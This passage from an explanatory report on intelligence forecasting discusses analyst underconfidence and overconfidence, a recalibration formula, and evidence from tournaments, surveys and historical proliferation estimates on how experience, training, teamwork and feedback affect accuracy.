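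Canadian analysts can be underconfident even when nobody will hold them to account for their answers. This weakens the explanation that accountability makes them underconfident but doesn't refute it, because analysts may carry habits from work into an anonymous test. Kelly and Mandel suggest that the true-or-false task resembles analysts' normal work more closely than the ranges do. The statements were also fairly easy, so the hard–easy effect could have produced the same underconfidence.

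In the tournament's fourth year, GJP ran its own accountability experiment, described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). It randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged on their accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning, or on both. On GJP's scale, the average forecast of the group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the group judged on reasoning and 0.30 for the group judged on both. In a separate comparison, a group with no accountability scored 0.41, against 0.28 for one judged on accuracy. But those two groups were not well matched, and the forecasters without accountability also received no feedback.

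IAS analysts were probably most like the forecasters judged on their reasoning, because the analysts had to persuade a manager but never saw a score. Chang and colleagues did not report whether any group was over- or underconfident. Their results are evidence that accountability can affect accuracy and that its form matters, but they do not show whether it makes people too cautious.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

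Working in national security does not seem to make people cautious in general. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) found that national security officials were overconfident. He surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023. They were attending the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College, and nearly three quarters were serving military personnel.

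Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

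The officials had some knowledge, since statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but they claimed to know far more than they did. All 19 groups that took the survey were overconfident, as were both civilians and military officers. Officials were still overconfident when asked for words instead of numbers, and statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

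Friedman also collected 2,546 forecasts, on questions such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Participants were even more overconfident on these than on the factual questions. He cautions that the forecasts may have been harder, so the difference does not prove that thinking about the future makes people more overconfident. Still, the main result was not limited to questions of fact.

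Part of the problem was that officials tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman showed some officials a statement and others its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more. The average probabilities the two groups gave should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

The officials answered quickly and individually, mostly on topics outside their specialities. Friedman presents their answers as a measure of intuition, not of how officials make real decisions. IAS analysts knew their regions, had time to look things up, and had to satisfy reviewers. They also chose what to forecast, whereas survey writers may favour facts that surprise people. The officials' overconfidence therefore does not contradict the Canadian findings, but it suggests that the Canadians' caution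 came more from their regional knowledge, the questions or the review process than from a general habit among people in national security.

Friedman gave a random group of officials about two minutes of reading, which explained that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all would have scored better with less certainty. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not see the reading, and about nine tenths of the improvement came from less extreme probabilities. The same advice could harm people who are already too cautious. In Kelly and Mandel's study, the course lowered analysts' confidence across the board, which improved their ranges but made them more underconfident on the true-or-false statements.

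### Correcting the Canadian forecasts

Since the Canadian analysts were too cautious, Mandel and Barnes tried making their forecasts more extreme after the fact. They replaced each probability *f* with a new one, *t*:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

The formula raises the odds of a forecast to the power *a*. When *a* is 1, nothing changes. When it is greater than 1, probabilities move away from 50%, and when it is less than 1, they move towards it. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. For example, a forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives about 11.2, and odds of 11.2 to 1 are a probability of about 92%. By the same method, 60% becomes about 71% and 90% becomes about 99%.

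Correcting for underconfidence cut the typical gap between the analysts' stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Moving each forecast to the nearest point on the analysts' own scale worked almost as well, leaving a gap of 4.6 points. Overall accuracy improved less, with the Brier score falling from 0.074 to about 0.060 and discrimination unchanged. Underconfidence therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the original score. The rest came from forecasts that did not distinguish well enough between events that happened and events that did not.

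Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 as the value of *a* using the same 1,514 forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the correction was bound to look good. This probably exaggerates the benefit only slightly, because they had many forecasts and only one number to choose. A bigger worry is that the analysts or their topics might change. It would be fairer to choose *a* using the earlier reports and test it on the later ones.

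They advise other agencies not to copy the correction before studying their own forecasts. The statements that Friedman's officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and the correction would raise that 90% to 99%. It could also backfire in Canada if officials had already learned that this division's "likely" meant "very likely", because they would then adjust a forecast that had already been corrected.

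Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence work. An underconfident analyst knows more than the report conveys, while an overconfident one gives officials a false sense of safety. Some military operations, for instance, are worth attempting only if they are almost sure to succeed. The Brier score does not reflect this difference. If the true chance is 80%, forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same expected score.

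Underconfidence can still lead to bad decisions when a government acts only above a certain probability. Suppose it will evacuate its embassy if the chance of a coup reaches 85%. The analysts write 75%, so the staff stay, even though the corrected forecast of 92% would be more accurate. Underconfidence can also waste money. If analysts give a 10% chance to attacks that almost never happen, the government may keep paying for protection it doesn't need.

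## What experience, training and feedback add to accuracy

Most of the Canadian analysts' error came from failing to tell which events would happen, not from underconfidence. An agency could try to reduce this error by keeping its analysts longer, hiring people with more expertise, training analysts, or showing them how accurate they have been. There is some evidence on each, but only the evidence on training and teamwork comes from randomised experiments.

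### Experience at the IAS

Senior IAS analysts discriminated better than junior ones between events that happened and events that didn't. The area under the ROC curve was 0.951 for senior analysts and 0.909 for junior ones. This means that, given a random event that happened and a random one that didn't, senior analysts rated the wrong one as more likely 4.9% of the time and junior analysts 9.1% of the time, counting each tie as half an error.

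Mandel and Barnes consider this a useful improvement, but the evidence comes from very few people. Barnes generally classed analysts as senior once they had spent more than four years in the IAS, with exceptions for those who had worked in a similar unit or knew their region unusually well. Seven of the 15 analysts were senior for at least part of the study, and they wrote 68% of the forecasts. The statistical test compared 1,027 senior forecasts with 487 junior ones without accounting for who wrote them, so two or three unusually good senior analysts could have produced the whole difference. Weaker analysts may also have been more likely to leave before their fifth year, which would make the senior group better even if nobody improved. Comparing the earlier and later forecasts of the two analysts who became senior during the study would be a fairer test of experience, but two people are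 too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Expertise in EPJ and GJP

In EPJ, by contrast, specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields. The two results are compatible because Mandel and Barnes compared specialists who had been in the job for different lengths of time, while Tetlock compared specialists with highly educated professionals forecasting outside their fields. Those outsiders could follow the news and knew roughly how often governments fall or wars break out. Both groups easily beat undergraduates, so general knowledge of politics seems to have helped, while a specialist's extra knowledge added little over the long periods that EPJ covered.

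The value of specialist knowledge also depends on the topic. In forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

GJP asked forecasters to rate their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. Moore and colleagues found that these ratings had little relation to accuracy or calibration, but the ratings were a poor measure of expertise. In the second year, GJP asked forecasters which fifth they belonged to, by expertise, among the people answering the question. Their average answer was 2.44, but correct answers would have averaged 3. In the third year, GJP asked how confident they were in their forecast, which is not the same as expertise.

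Tests of what forecasters knew were more informative. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gave GJP forecasters true-or-false statements about current affairs, such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. Among 743 people who forecast in both of the first two years, those who knew more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.22. This means political knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Intelligence test scores had the same correlation with accuracy. Both correlations would probably be higher in the general public, because nearly all of GJP's volunteers were clever and well informed, so their scores varied less. Foxes were not significantly more accurate than hedgehogs, but GJP sorted people into the two types with a single question about how they saw themselves.

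Although these measures explain little, some people were consistently better forecasters than others. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average, which luck alone would not produce.

### Training and teamwork

GJP tested training in all four years of the tournament, using courses designed to take no more than an hour. Among people who worked alone, those with probability training had Brier scores 10% better than those without it in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Scenario training, which GJP tested separately only in the first year, improved scores by 11%.

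These percentages cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions. That weakens the randomisation a little, because training may have affected who kept going. In the first year, the comparison included 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 with probability training. Differences in who kept going can't fully explain the benefit from training, because Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit in the first year when they included nearly everyone who had started.

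It is less clear which parts of the training helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts were more accurate when people said they had looked at how often similar events had happened. They were no more accurate when people cited the course's advice on political science, such as considering the interests of powerful people or the influence of international institutions. But forecasters chose which principles to cite, and they may have looked for similar events mainly on questions where good examples were easy to find.

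Even two minutes of reading helped the very overconfident officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

Working in a team helped more than training did. In the middle weeks of a question in GJP's second year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.39, compared with 0.36 for those with only training, 0.32 for those with only a team, and 0.28 for those with both. Team members who commented more also tended to be more accurate. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasting later and updating more often did not account for the teams' advantage.

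In GJP's first year, forecasters who could see other people's forecasts but not discuss them did better than those who worked alone and worse than teams, so discussion seems to improve accuracy more than seeing others' forecasts does by itself. GJP also taught team members how to explain their forecasts and criticise each other constructively, and some of the teams' advantage may have come from that training.

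Mandel and Barnes suggest that IAS analysts may have gained from working with managers and colleagues, much as GJP's forecasters gained from working in teams. That is plausible, but GJP's teams were unusual in that members dealt with each other only online and their only shared task was to forecast accurately. Moore and colleagues suspect that this freed them from the pressure to agree that often harms group decisions. An analyst discussing a draft with a manager may find it harder to disagree.

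The superforecasters' results partly reflect selection, elite teams and extra effort, so they do not show how much an ordinary team or a short course can achieve. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". They updated their forecasts more often than members of ordinary teams, and in the second year they answered 95 questions on average, against 61. GJP moved all its top performers into elite teams, which left no equally good group in ordinary teams to compare them with. Some of them had probably been lucky in the first year, so one would expect the group to do somewhat worse in the second. It did not, which suggests that the elite teams or the extra effort helped.

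### When experts can learn from experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and others whose intuitions served them well. They set out to write about their disagreements and found that they agreed on most things. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argues that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen and they have the chance to learn those signs through practice and feedback.

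Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Such infections have early signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to recognise them. Stock traders have no such signs to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. An environment can have regular patterns and still involve chance, as poker does. Kahneman and Klein warn that experts who lack real skill can still feel sure of their intuitions, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

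Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting fails the test of regularity. They say Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers because the task is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. "Untrained newspaper readers" is a little unfair to the experts, since the people who matched the specialists in EPJ were experts in other fields. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed intelligence analysis among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

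The IAS analysts do not fit that description, but they had advantages. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas the analysts could research a question and discuss it with others. Most of their forecasts were also for less than a year ahead. There are usually more signs of whether a president will still be in office in six months than of who will be in power in ten years.

The analysts' success without routine scoring is harder to reconcile with the need for feedback, though they did get some feedback from events. An analyst who wrote that a president would win an election would soon learn the result, and could use it to judge which signs to trust next time. That should improve discrimination but do much less for calibration, because one election result can't show whether a forecast of 75% should have been 90%. To find that out, the analyst would have to collect many 75% forecasts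 and count how many came true.

This may be why the analysts discriminated well but were consistently underconfident, and why senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones but were just as underconfident. Mandel and Barnes expect that systematic feedback would help analysts and their managers see how well the analysts discriminate and become less cautious.

GJP provides only limited evidence that feedback improves calibration. Its forecasters saw their scores regularly, but Moore and colleagues found that people with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one. However, they were well calibrated from the start, so they had little to correct. The Canadian analysts had a larger and more consistent bias, which should be easier to correct once they know about it.

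### US forecasts of nuclear proliferation

An American example suggests that analysts can also improve by looking for gaps in what they know. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined US intelligence judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries wanted or would seek nuclear weapons. The default time horizon for these judgments was ten years. He could score 199 of them, and another 54 were too vague to score.

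In 1957 and 1958, the analysts were right in 21 of 43 judgments. Figures in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* imply that they would have been right 25 times if they had always said no. From 1960 to 1966, they were right in 135 of 156 judgments, compared with 100 for always saying no. Their high probabilities also became much better calibrated, as the table shows. The number of judgments is in brackets.

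| Stated probability | Share that proved true, 1957–58 | Share that proved true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% (17) | 76% (33) |
| 95% | 80% (5) | 82% (11) |
| 100% | 43% (14) | 94% (31) |

Miller concludes that the intelligence community learned from its early failures. In the 1950s, it repeatedly and wrongly expected seven countries, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and West Germany, to seek nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, it judged the same countries much more accurately.

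He considers several other explanations. President Kennedy gave proliferation a higher priority, but accuracy had already improved by 1960, before he took office. The board that oversaw the estimates had little turnover between 1958 and 1960. The new Corona spy satellites mostly photographed other countries' nuclear programmes. Vaguer language does not explain the improvement either, since the share of judgments too vague to score was slightly lower in the 1960s.

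The 199 judgments provide less evidence of learning than their number suggests, because analysts repeatedly assessed the same countries. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgments each. Once analysts stopped expecting West Germany to build a bomb, each later estimate could add another correct judgment. The share of correct judgments rose from 56% in 1958 to 92% in 1960, then fell to 81% in 1961 and was 85% in 1963. This looks more like one big correction than steady growth in skill. The correction seems to have lasted, since 89% of the judgments in a 1974 estimate were right.

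The analysts could not have made this correction just by waiting to see what happened, because most ten-year forecasts from 1957 were still open in 1960. But US intelligence also wrote "postmortems" of some of its estimates to find gaps in the information and research behind them. Accuracy improved most for countries identified as intelligence targets in 1958, where the average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.520 to 0.065. The analysts may therefore have improved mainly by finding out what they were missing and getting better information.

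Kahneman and Klein may also have been too pessimistic about long-term political forecasting. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs specialised facilities, so it probably gives analysts more warning than a coup or an assassination.
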